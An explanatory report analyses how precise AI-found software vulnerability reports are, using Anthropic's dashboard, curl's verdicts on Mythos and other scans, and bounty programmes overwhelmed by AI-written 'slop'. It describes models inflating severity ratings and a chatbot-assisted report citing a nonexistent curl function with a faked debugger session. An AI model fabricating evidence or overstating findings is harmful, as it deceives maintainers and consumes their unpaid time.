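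Like Semgrep, Anthropic uses "true positive rate" to mean precision. It defines valid findings generously, counting duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside what the project promises to protect or are in code that a program can't normally reach. Many maintainers wouldn't consider such flaws vulnerabilities.

Anthropic counts this way because the firms reach their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report, and only the maintainer can say what the project will fix. This is reasonable, but it changes what the figure measures. Anthropic refers to both "real bugs" and real vulnerabilities when describing the firms' work, and it doesn't give separate totals for duplicates or for flaws that maintainers won't fix. The 94.2% is therefore best read as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as genuine defects. Anthropic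 describes the number of true positives as only one proxy for impact and warns that a firm may have misjudged some findings.

### What the 94% does not cover

The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, which leaves 31,590 without a verdict. The precision of the whole set could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if all of those are false, to 99%, if all are real. Neither extreme is likely, but Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample and can't narrow the range much.

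This selection could push the figure in either direction. A serious memory error often comes with a crash that a reviewer can reproduce, so serious findings may be easier to confirm than minor ones. But a model that overrates severity will put some of its worst mistakes in the top categories. The firms would have to review a random sample of the remaining candidates to estimate their precision.

The 94% figure also leaves out most of the reports Anthropic sent to maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without the same independent check. Some of these went to maintainers who had asked for untriaged findings. Anthropic warns that this group may contain false positives and gives no error rate for it. A maintainer who receives a report directly therefore can't assume that it has a 94% chance of being right.

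According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the findings the company had reported were duplicates of its other findings. Anthropic stopped counting these, along with some findings it withdrew, so its totals for all reports to maintainers, direct reports and acknowledgements were lower on 2 November than a month earlier. Some maintainers had evidently received the same flaw from Anthropic more than once.

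### What maintainers' replies and patches can show

The dashboard's later stages come closer to a maintainer's verdict, but none amounts to one. "Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer responded, even if the response was to reject the finding.

Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than its count of true positives, but the share of reports that maintainers have patched, 12%, is a poor estimate of precision. Although a patch shows that somebody thought the code needed changing, maintainers also patch ordinary bugs, so the 629 patches don't represent 629 confirmed vulnerabilities. The other 4,458 reports aren't necessarily false alarms, because many are recent and maintainers have long queues.

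The number of public identifiers can also overstate or understate the number of vulnerabilities. Maintainers and numbering authorities had issued 733 identifiers for Anthropic's findings, comprising 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. One finding can have both, and some have several. For example, the published list gives two CVEs for a single memory flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. Some projects fixed flaws without publishing an advisory.

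Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has changed a finding's details after recording them. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details that would change if they did. It releases the details once the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that it matches. The ledger held 7,349 of these entries on 2 November. A matching hash doesn't establish that a finding is correct. The ledger also can't be used to check the 94.2%, because it lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which would not normally include the 367 that the firms rejected.

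### How many serious findings stayed serious?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), an update on the programme that gave partners access to Mythos Preview, reports 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those, judging separately whether each finding was real and whether it was as serious as the model had estimated.

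| Verdict on findings rated high or critical | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and still high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |
| Total assessed | 1,752 | |

The false discovery rate was 9.4% if any valid finding counts as correct. For someone who wants to know which reports are urgent, the error rate was 37.6%, and three-quarters of those errors were exaggerated severity ratings.

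Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings were about as accurate as the assessed ones. The assumption is safer here than it would be for all the candidates, because the model had rated all 6,202 as high or critical severity. It would still be wrong if the reviewers had started with the most convincing findings.

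The share of valid findings was 90.6% in May and 94.2% in November, but this doesn't show that the models improved. The May figure covers only findings rated high or critical, while the November figure covers all severity levels and includes findings from more models.

Claude's severity ratings seem much better in the November dashboard than in May. They exactly matched the outside firms' ratings for 88% of the 1,868 findings compared. Claude had rated 1,430 of these high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 (96%) in those categories. In May, the equivalent share among valid findings was 69%.

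Selection probably explains part of the difference. The comparison covers only findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones. A finding that a firm had downgraded from high to low would be less likely to be on the ledger. Newer models may also have become better at rating severity, but the published totals don't separate the two effects.

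Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%). They lowered most of the others to high. Overall, the firms lowered the rating of 169 findings and raised it for 56. Anthropic attributes the lower ratings to the firms' use of each project's own severity rules, which Claude usually doesn't have access to when it rates a finding.

### curl's verdicts on three reviews

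curl is a command-line tool and a library that other programs build in. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counts more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. He also publishes what happens to the reports curl receives, so curl offers an unusually clear view of how maintainers judge AI findings.

In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl for the project. The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The model had used several subagents to read files in parallel, and had confirmed the findings itself by rereading the source code for each candidate before recording it.

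curl's security team spent several hours on the five findings. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. Precision was 20% if only vulnerabilities count and 40% if any real defect does, though five findings are too few to give a reliable rate.

The three false positives described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The code did behave as the model's reports described, so rereading it was unlikely to expose these mistakes. The model would have had to compare that behaviour with the documentation.

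The real vulnerability became CVE-2026-8286. According to curl's advisory, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026) reproduces, curl could reuse an open connection for a new transfer even when their encryption settings differed. The curl project rated the vulnerability's severity as Low.

The same report described about twenty defects that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among these. On this evidence, the model was much better at finding defects in curl's code than at deciding which of them mattered for security.

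Trail of Bits, a security company, then reviewed curl in June, in partnership with OpenAI. One of its engineers spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week June 12, 2026*, wrote that the curl project was treating one of these as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were a mix of unclear documentation, bugs to fix and "a few false positives".

That is 1 in 22, or about 5%, but it doesn't mean the other 21 issues were false alarms. The issues varied in severity, and Trail of Bits may not have presented all of them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg did not say how many of the other 21 were real defects.

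The confirmed one appears to be CVE-2026-11564. Its entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, *CURL-CVE-2026-11564*, credits Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI". The flaw affects programs using curl that first rely on the operating system's list of trusted certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, and then switch to their own list. After the switch, curl could go on trusting the system's list.

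People had checked these findings before they reached curl, but a few were still false positives. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet*, which describes the wider programme, that engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it. They reproduced the evidence, compared each finding with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed severity.

### The same 45 findings, counted two ways

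The largest of these batches came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which curl had asked to examine its code. Stenberg recounts that the project received an automated email on 5 November disclosing "45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner rated one Medium and the other 44 Low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs separately, which curl's developers had not yet analysed when Stenberg described the batch.

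Stenberg then published the team's verdicts on the 45. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards.

| What counts as a correct finding | Correct | Precision | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a vulnerability | 5 of 45 | 11% | 89% |
| Any real defect | 41 of 45 | 91% | 9% |

Both rows cover the same findings, assessed by the same judges. They differ only in how the 36 ordinary bugs are counted, which changes precision by 80 percentage points, more than any difference between models or tools in the controlled studies.

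It also explains most of the contrast with the dashboard. Anthropic's definition of a valid finding includes real bugs that a maintainer won't treat as vulnerabilities, so the comparable figure to its 94% is curl's 91%. The two figures are close partly by chance, since they come from different software and reviewers.

Which row is more useful depends on the reader. A developer who wants to improve curl would welcome 41 real defects among 45 reports. Curl's security team has to decide whether each finding needs a CVE, an advisory and a warning to users, and for that purpose 40 of the 45 reports had the wrong label.

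The scanner's threshold for the lowest category of vulnerability differed from curl's. Exaggerated severity wasn't the main problem, because the scanner had already rated nearly everything Low. It had also put 23 other defects in a separate list instead of labelling them vulnerabilities.

That boundary is partly a matter of policy. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that curl treats an issue as "just a bug" if it carries no security risk or a risk too small to count as Low. In the weeks before the batch arrived, he had said that he meant to reject more reports of flaws that don't hurt any users or existing applications. He complained about AI models combining options in sequences that nobody is likely to use, or whose effects would be so obvious that a programmer would notice them at once.

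curl had therefore raised its threshold for Low by the time it judged the 45 findings. Stenberg put the usual share of reports that end up as "just a bug" at 43%, while in this batch it was 80%. The stricter threshold may account for some of that increase. If curl would once have accepted ten of the 36 bugs as Low vulnerabilities, precision under the old standard would have been 33%. The 91% figure would be the same under either standard, because it doesn't depend on where curl draws the line.

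### Is curl typical?

curl is harder to find flaws in than most software. Before the Mythos scan, its developers had already used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, which led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months. They had also used fuzzing and traditional analysers for years. Given the base rates, the same scanner would probably be more precise on a project that nobody had searched so thoroughly.

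This argument has limits, because curl still contained many vulnerabilities. The release of 24 June fixed 18, then a record for the project. Stenberg's *Release presentation* lists 14 as Low severity and four as Medium. The October release fixed another 22. The Mythos report in May included only one of the vulnerabilities fixed in June, so a lack of flaws can't explain why it had so few findings. But developers had fixed all of these vulnerabilities by November, and the remaining flaws were presumably harder to find.

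OSS Scanner had done much better earlier, on 15 September, when Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find CVE-2026-92392, a use-after-free in curl's upload code. In the worst case, a malicious server could run its own program on the computer uploading a file. Stenberg thought this would be extremely difficult in practice and a crash much more likely, so curl rated the flaw High instead of Critical. It had rated only two other flaws High since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

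Tong's report included everything needed to reproduce the flaw, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours. The team then brought the next release forward by two weeks. This finding would count the same as one rated Low in a precision figure, although it may have mattered more to curl's users than the five vulnerabilities from November combined.

These scans also show that an empty result is weak evidence that code is secure. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that his company, AISLE, ran its own system on the code and sent curl 29 reports. Six of them became CVEs within days, all rated Low.

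### Who decides what is a vulnerability?

Up to four parties may judge the same finding: the model, a reviewer working for the company that ran it, the maintainer, and an outside body that assigns identifiers or scores. These parties can reach different verdicts even when they agree on every technical fact.

curl, for example, rated CVE-2026-11564, the certificate flaw from the Trail of Bits review, as Low. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11564* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the same flaw 9.1 out of 10, which is Critical. A finding that rated the flaw Critical would count as correct in an evaluation that used the catalogue, but as a severe exaggeration in one that used curl's rating.

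The catalogue uses CVSS, a standard formula that scores a flaw's severity from its characteristics. curl has stopped using CVSS, and its security team instead chooses one of four severity levels based on what it knows about the code and how people use it. In this case, curl's advisory, *CVE-2026-11564* (2026), says the flaw affects only builds that trust the operating system's list by default, an option on Windows and Apple systems. A program would also have to switch lists partway through to be at risk.

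High scores can cause trouble for people who never use the affected feature. Stenberg has heard from users whose contracts require them to deal with scanner alerts within a set number of days. He also describes security products that in effect push people into deleting parts of their operating system to silence an alert.

Maintainers know their own software best, but they aren't neutral. Each vulnerability that curl accepts requires an advisory and a CVE and creates work for everyone who distributes the program, so an overloaded team has a reason to call a borderline flaw a bug. Researchers, in turn, may want a CVE for the credit, and AI companies benefit from a high count of confirmed vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose the firms that produced its 94% figure. None of this shows that anyone judged dishonestly, but these incentives make it more useful for outsiders to see the reasons for a verdict.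 curl has begun to assess less serious reports in public, where anyone can object.

A reporter who disagrees with a maintainer can appeal. In *a CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer describes the first such case since curl gained the right to assign its own CVEs. Somebody had reported that the function that compares a website's name with the names on its certificate went wrong when the name began with a dot. The curl project agreed that this was a bug but declined to call it a vulnerability. In February 2026, the reporter took the case to MITRE, the authority of last resort.

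MITRE's part of the process took until June, when Stenberg learned that curl's decision would stand. He called the procedure "super weird and totally opaque for everyone involved". If the appeal had succeeded, any study that used CVEs to judge whether findings were correct would have had to count the report as a correct finding instead of a false alarm, even though the code had not changed.

The right to appeal also limits how far a maintainer can raise the threshold. curl's developers considered dismissing every issue rated Low, but decided against it because another authority could assign a CVE to a real vulnerability if curl refused to.

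Projects differ on what counts as a vulnerability, so a model can judge its findings correctly only if it has the project's rules. Trail of Bits reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that models rate everything as critical unless they have explicit guidance. The company's general-purpose tool for removing false positives helped to a limited extent, but project-specific documents worked better. The security documentation of PyCA, which maintains Python cryptography software, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. The most consistent results came from a file in the project that listed the documents for models to consult.

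Trail of Bits gives no before-and-after figures for this, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is consistent with what happened at curl, where documentation resolved all three false positives in the Mythos report.

### What vendors say about their own error rates

Other companies have praised the models' precision, usually without giving the numbers needed to check their claims. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which had early access to Mythos Preview, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Because the code was its own, Cloudflare didn't need an outside maintainer to accept the findings. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Neither company has given a percentage or explained whether ordinary bugs count as correct findings.

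XBOW credited the same model with "absolutely unprecedented precision" for the amount of text it processes, though Anthropic again quotes this without a figure. Trail of Bits describes the output of one of its methods, which looks for new variants of old vulnerabilities, as "almost exclusively high-signal". OpenAI concedes in its account of its joint programme with Trail of Bits that frontier models produce many false positives, which also helps to explain why customers would need the engineers' review.

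In the programme's first week, Trail of Bits sent 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects, and maintainers had merged 37 of them by the time the company published its account. The changes included new tests, features and improvements to how projects release their software, so the share merged doesn't measure what proportion of reported vulnerabilities were real.

AISLE's result on curl is easier to assess because curl's maintainers judged the reports. Six CVEs from 29 reports gives a precision of at least 21% if only vulnerabilities count. Fort does not give the outcomes of the other 23 reports, which could include ordinary bugs, duplicates, false alarms or vulnerabilities that curl had yet to confirm.

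## How have maintainers responded to false AI-written reports?

The reports from Anthropic, Trail of Bits and AISLE came from companies with a reputation to protect. Well before then, maintainers were getting reports from strangers who had asked a chatbot to find a vulnerability and passed on its answer without checking it. Maintainers call these reports AI slop because they look professional but have no substance. Some projects have stopped paying for reports, while others ban the senders or ask for stronger proof. Few projects have published figures showing whether these measures work, and the fullest record again comes from curl.

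### How curl's bounty ended

curl launched its bug bounty in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs a website for reporting vulnerabilities and paying rewards. A low-severity flaw earned $500 and a critical one up to $10,000, and a separate fund called the Internet Bug Bounty covered the cost. Researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities before the programme closed, according to Stenberg's announcement, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

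In January 2024, Stenberg published a post about invented reports called "The I in LLM stands for intelligence". It is the first entry in *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of AI's effects on open-source software. He dates the bounty's decline to the second half of 2024 and says it sped up badly in 2025. The reports that weren't obvious slop also got worse. He presumed that AI had misled their senders too, and that they had hidden their use of it better.

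At FOSDEM, a European open-source conference, Stenberg estimated that one in six security reports to curl used to describe a real flaw and that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). His written announcement gives consistent figures, with more than 15% of reports confirmed in earlier years and less than 5% from 2025.

These figures measure precision, counting only vulnerabilities as correct, so the failures include reports of ordinary bugs. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes the same 5% of reports as "legitimate", which makes the rest sound less useful than they were. People also wrote some of the failed reports without AI. Stenberg suggested that researchers may have found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years, which would have lowered precision even if nobody had used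 a chatbot.

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, and none of them identified a vulnerability. This is not very unusual, because even at the old rate of one in six, a batch of seven would contain no vulnerability 28% of the time, and at a rate of 5% it would happen 70% of the time. The main burden was the pace, since the team has to treat each report as possibly serious until someone disproves it.

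On 14 January, Stenberg proposed a public change to curl's documentation that would end the bounty, and news sites reported it before he announced it himself on 26 January. The bounty closed at the end of the month. curl would no longer pay for reports of any severity, and it asked people to use GitHub's private reporting form or email instead of HackerOne. It would also continue to "ban and publicly ridicule" anyone who sent slop. According to the new notice in curl's documentation, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project also won't help researchers collect rewards from anyone else for flaws in curl.

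After about a month on GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne, but without the rewards. Axios describes this as reopening submissions after a hiatus, although curl had accepted reports through GitHub and by email in the meantime.

### Anatomy of a false report

One of Stenberg's examples is a report submitted through HackerOne in May 2025. The sender claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in how curl 8.13.0 handled HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. According to Brockmeier, the sender supplied what a maintainer would normally ask for: a description of the test set-up, a proof of concept, and output from GDB, a debugger used to inspect programs when they crash.

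The function that the sender called vulnerable did not exist in curl. The debugger session was also fake, so there was no evidence that curl had crashed. In the terms used earlier, this was an invented finding, and it gave the maintainers nothing to fix.

Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on this report, partly because he had little experience of such reports then. They can take a long time to disprove. Searching for a function's name takes seconds, but finding nothing doesn't prove the report false. The function could be in another version of curl or in a library that curl calls, or the sender could have mistyped its name. If the proof of concept does nothing, the maintainer may have set up the test differently. Each piece of fake evidence also makes the others more believable, because a maintainer who reads a detailed record of a crash may assume that the sender ran something.

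Ruling out all these innocent explanations takes the maintainer more work than writing a prompt took the sender. Asking the sender for help tends to make things worse. Stenberg said the typical reply was an apology and an admission of error, evidently written by the chatbot, so the maintainer ends up talking to a machine through the sender. He also pointed out that anyone can ask a chatbot to make a problem sound horrible, and said that with $10,000 on offer for a critical flaw, senders labelled every report critical.

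Other false reports are about code that does exist. Stenberg's recorded talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* includes examples of false alarms about common C functions such as `strcpy`, which copies text from one place in memory to another and is dangerous only when the text may not fit. A maintainer can't dismiss such a report by searching for the function's name, and has to work out how long the text could be at that point in the program.

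Axios quotes an estimate that each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's unpaid time. If every report took that long, a project would spend 12 to 48 hours on reports for each real vulnerability it found when one report in six is real, and 60 to 240 hours when one in 30 is. The estimate isn't specific to curl, and maintainers who have seen many fakes can probably reject crude ones much faster.

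Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, also described low-quality AI-written reports in December 2024. In a comment quoted by RedMonk, he worried most about maintainers who handle reports alone and may not know that AI-generated ones are common. According to Stenberg, the median open-source project has a single maintainer. Larson advised treating such reports as if they were malicious, according to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*.

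### What the Linux Foundation survey measured

The widest survey of the problem covers pull requests (proposed code changes), not vulnerability reports. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, a press release of 20 October 2026, reports that an estimated 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality and AI-generated, or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors.

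The 25% figure is based on estimates from only 111 of the 234 contributors and maintainers surveyed by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. According to *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026), the foundation recruited people through its own newsletters and social media and through partners, including Red Hat, which sponsored the survey. Maintainers who receive many low-quality AI-written submissions may have been more likely to answer. Nobody checked the pull requests, so the figure is an average of people's impressions.

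The respondents may also have had different things in mind. The press release uses "low-quality" and "AI slop" as synonyms. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes the same quarter of pull requests as "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good code written with AI and bad code written without it.

The differences between large projects and the rest are more informative than the estimate itself, since the same weaknesses affect both groups. Among all maintainers, 59% said they were receiving more contributions than before generative AI became widely used. In large projects, 69% said this, and 64% said reviews now took longer. Burnout was the most common concern in large projects, at 63%, just ahead of the quality of contributions, at 60%, while smaller projects put quality first. Large projects have more reviewers to share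 the work, but this evidently hasn't been enough.

Carter writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that reviewers in large projects increasingly see code that looks clean at first but lacks proper tests or doesn't fit the rest of the program. False security reports cause the same difficulty, because readers can no longer take polish as a sign of care.

Of the 119 people who answered the survey's question about AI policies, 35% said their project had a formal policy permitting AI use and 10% said it banned AI contributions. Another 23% planned to write a policy, and 32% had none and no plans for one. About a quarter of projects had no way to check AI-assisted contributions. Three-quarters of maintainers used AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic.

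About six in ten contributors in the sample said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. But the sample probably underrepresents people who send low-quality AI-generated work to strangers' projects, because they are unlikely to read the Linux Foundation's newsletter and fill in its survey.

Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, avoids part of this problem by examining pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. Their number began to rise in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. The study still depends on maintainers' judgment of what is slop, and it omits bad contributions that maintainers closed without calling them slop.

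### Google's freeze and the bounty platforms

Google has paid outsiders for vulnerabilities in its open-source projects since August 2022, with rewards from $100 to $31,337. In March 2026 it reported a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" to this programme. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) says that some reports gave invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, but these were in code no attacker could reach or had little effect on security.

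Google began asking for stronger proof for some reports and stopped offering rewards for certain less serious flaws. Acceptable proof included a reproduction of the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, or a fix that the project had already merged. In a statement, Google asked for "higher-quality proof", which someone using AI could supply. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes that statement but presents the change as a refusal to accept AI-generated reports, a claim other outlets repeated.

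The stricter rules didn't solve the problem. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme. On social media, it blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Poireault (2026) writes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google still accepts supply-chain reports, which concern ways to tamper with software before it reaches users, and will deal with everything it had already received. It plans to redesign the suspended part and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

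Google did not say how many submissions it received or what share were valid. Its complaints in March suggest that "not valid" includes real bugs with no security effect, as it would for curl. "Automated" could also cover reports from older scanners, though AI is the most likely cause, given the March statement.

Companies that run bug bounties for others have seen similar surges. Submissions to Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI and Motorola, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The number of valid reports could still have risen. If a platform went from 100 reports with 50 valid to 400 reports with 100 valid, the number of valid reports would have doubled, but the triage team would have 300 invalid reports to read instead of 50.

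Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports". HackerOne also paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid for curl's rewards. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) says this was because AI had sped up reporting, and reports were arriving faster than recipients could sort them and fix the flaws. Accurate reports can cause this problem as well as false ones.

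### Which measures have had any effect?

No project has tested its measures in a controlled way. Most of the evidence comes from Stenberg's account of what happened at curl after each change.

| Measure | Who tried it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ending payment | curl | Slop had stopped by April 2026, though other things had changed too |
| Banning senders | curl | Senders could open a new account the next day |
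| Public ridicule | curl | It helped to some degree, but slop kept coming |
| Requiring senders to disclose AI use | curl | It worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it |
| Requiring stronger proof | Google | Google froze product reports about six months later |
| Reputation scores and submission limits | curl, through HackerOne | Stenberg found them insufficient |
| Filtering by the platform | HackerOne | The company has described its aims but not given results |

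Disclosure rules fail because senders who expect a maintainer to distrust AI have good reason to hide that they used it, and the maintainer can't check. Vanderose found that contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of slop pull requests, including 1% where they did so after a maintainer asked. Even among the contributors in the Linux Foundation survey, who were probably more conscientious, about one in five never mentioned using AI. Disclosure rules can still help when contributors are honest. The Linux kernel, for example, asks for an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model, so that reviewers know how a change was made.

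Reputation systems and bans both depend on the sender having something to lose, and a new account has no history. A project that refused reports from new accounts would turn away every first-time reporter, including those who had found a real vulnerability. At curl, ridicule seems to have worked slightly better than bans, perhaps because some people send reports under their own names to build a reputation.

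Requiring proof is more promising in principle, but its value depends on what counts as proof. The false HTTP/3 report came with a proof of concept, so a rule that only asked for one would not have stopped it. A reproduction in OSS-Fuzz is harder to fake because the triage team can run it in a standard set-up and see whether the program fails. Google's later freeze is weak evidence that such rules fail, because the stricter standard applied to only some reports and people may have ignored it. Even with such a rule, someone at Google has to open each submission to check for the proof.

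curl's own pull requests show what happens when a machine can do that first check. In January 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop had not been a problem there, even though other projects were complaining about it. About 200 automated jobs build and test each proposed change, and nobody at curl needs to spend time on one until it passes. A written argument that some code is dangerous can't go through the same tests, which helps to explain why slop overwhelmed curl's security team but not its code reviewers.

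Google has also changed its rewards in other programmes, raising the top Android reward to $1.5 million and lowering payouts for Chrome, to favour serious flaws that AI is less likely to find (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). This keeps an incentive for skilled researchers and makes low-effort automated reports less profitable, but there are no figures yet on whether the quality of reports has changed.

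Stenberg also rejected a proposal to charge a small fee for each report. Fees might deter careless senders, but he thought collecting them from around the world and handling disputes would create more work. Fees would also put off some people with legitimate reports.

HackerOne told Help Net Security (*AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026) that it was focusing on ways to "filter noise early" and bring credible reports forward. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a working party preparing policy templates and advice on spotting AI-assisted reports. Its guidance could at least help isolated maintainers learn about slop without going through what Stenberg did.

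### Why did curl's reports improve?

Zorz reports that by April 2026, Stenberg said curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports". It was instead receiving more and more good reports, "almost all done with the help of AI". The end of bounty payments less than three months earlier may have contributed to this change, as may better models and curl's two changes of reporting channel.

Stenberg suspected that rewards explained much of the slop, because a sender could try many times with almost no effort and needed only one success. For example, if a report takes five minutes to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $500, the sender makes an average of $60 an hour.

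Other evidence from the time doesn't fit this explanation well. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including the programming language Ruby and the web framework Rails. Their report numbers stayed mostly flat or fell slightly over the same four quarters in which curl's rose sharply, so money alone can't explain why curl had so much more slop. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said such reports had increased by 600% at a project that had never had a bounty. curl's own bounty had also run for about five years before the decline began, and the change in 2024 and 2025 was that reports became easier to produce.

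On 4 February, Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending the bounty "may not make much difference". The bounty had ended only four days earlier, and many people sending reports may not have known, so the early data is weak evidence.

Better models are a more plausible explanation for the good reports than the removal of the reward. Removing a reward can discourage careless people, but it can't make the remaining reporters better at finding vulnerabilities. It should also reduce the number of reports, yet the number of good reports at curl kept growing. Someone who would have reported a flaw in an invented function in 2025 could have reported a real defect in 2026 by using a newer model that reads and runs the code.

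Better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because slop did not fade everywhere at about the same time. Bugcrowd was receiving mostly invalid reports in March, Nextcloud paused its bounty in April, and in October Google still found the vast majority of automated submissions invalid. People reporting to those programmes could use the same models as people reporting to curl, or newer ones, but all three programmes paid rewards and curl did not. This difference is the best evidence that ending payment helped reduce slop.

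The comparison is loose. curl was well known for publicly ridiculing senders of slop, which may have driven some of them elsewhere. The programmes also cover different software and have different standards for a valid report. Stenberg's "slop" is a narrower category than Google's "not valid", which appears to include genuine bugs that don't matter for security, and curl kept receiving many reports of such bugs. Most plausibly, better models produced the good reports and the loss of the bounty removed some of the worst ones, but the public figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

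### Valid reports that strict rules turn away

When asked for advice at FOSDEM, Stenberg said that there were many ways to limit reports, but that all of them made reporting harder for everyone, including those with real findings.

Suspected AI use is an especially poor reason to reject a report now that good reports involve AI too. Suppose that 90% of a project's valid reports and 90% of its false ones come from people using AI. Rejecting every AI-assisted report would leave precision unchanged and discard 90% of the valid reports. At curl, such a rule would have excluded nearly all the good reports that Stenberg described in April, as well as the serious use-after-free that Anthropic's scanner helped to find in September.

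Stenberg's policy is narrower. He bans people who send slop, but he welcomes the use of AI by people who verify the results, and he uses AI tools on curl himself.

Maintainers struggle to tell the two kinds of sender apart before checking their reports. Stenberg listed several signs of an AI-written report: excessive politeness, perfect English, headings in title case, too many bullet points and too much text. These signs can help show who or what wrote the report, but they are weak evidence of whether the flaw exists. A researcher who found a real vulnerability and used a chatbot to write it up in a second language would send a report with most of them.

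Vanderose found that some maintainers rely on such impressions. Their reasons for closing or flagging pull requests ranged from concrete ones, such as code that failed to build, to "looks AI to me". Most gave no reason. This is understandable, because each explanation takes time and may only prompt another answer from a chatbot, but it means honest contributors don't know what to correct.

Ending payment carries a different risk, which is that skilled researchers will spend their time on projects that still pay. Stenberg expected curl's best reporters to keep reporting without a reward, and the growth in good reports by April suggests that enough people did. A less famous project might not keep enough reporters, since a CVE in curl earns a researcher more recognition than one in a little-known library.

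## What happens when most reports are accurate but there are too many?

By April 2026 curl was getting very few invented reports, but its security team was busier than ever. During this period, which Stenberg calls "high quality chaos", most reports were detailed and credible, and they arrived faster than the team could comfortably check them.

### curl's figures since March 2026

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March, when curl returned to HackerOne without its bounty. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities rose back to 15–16%, slightly above its 2024 level. Almost every reporter seemed to be using AI, though few named their tools and Stenberg inferred this from the reports' wording and detail.

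In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that reports in late May were arriving at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The table below converts these ratios into numbers, with 2024 set at 100 reports and the late May rate at 4.5 times the 2024 rate.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
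| 2024 | 100 | about 15% | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 225 | under 5% | 11 at most | at least 214 |
| 2026, from March | 450 | 15–16% | about 70 | about 380 |

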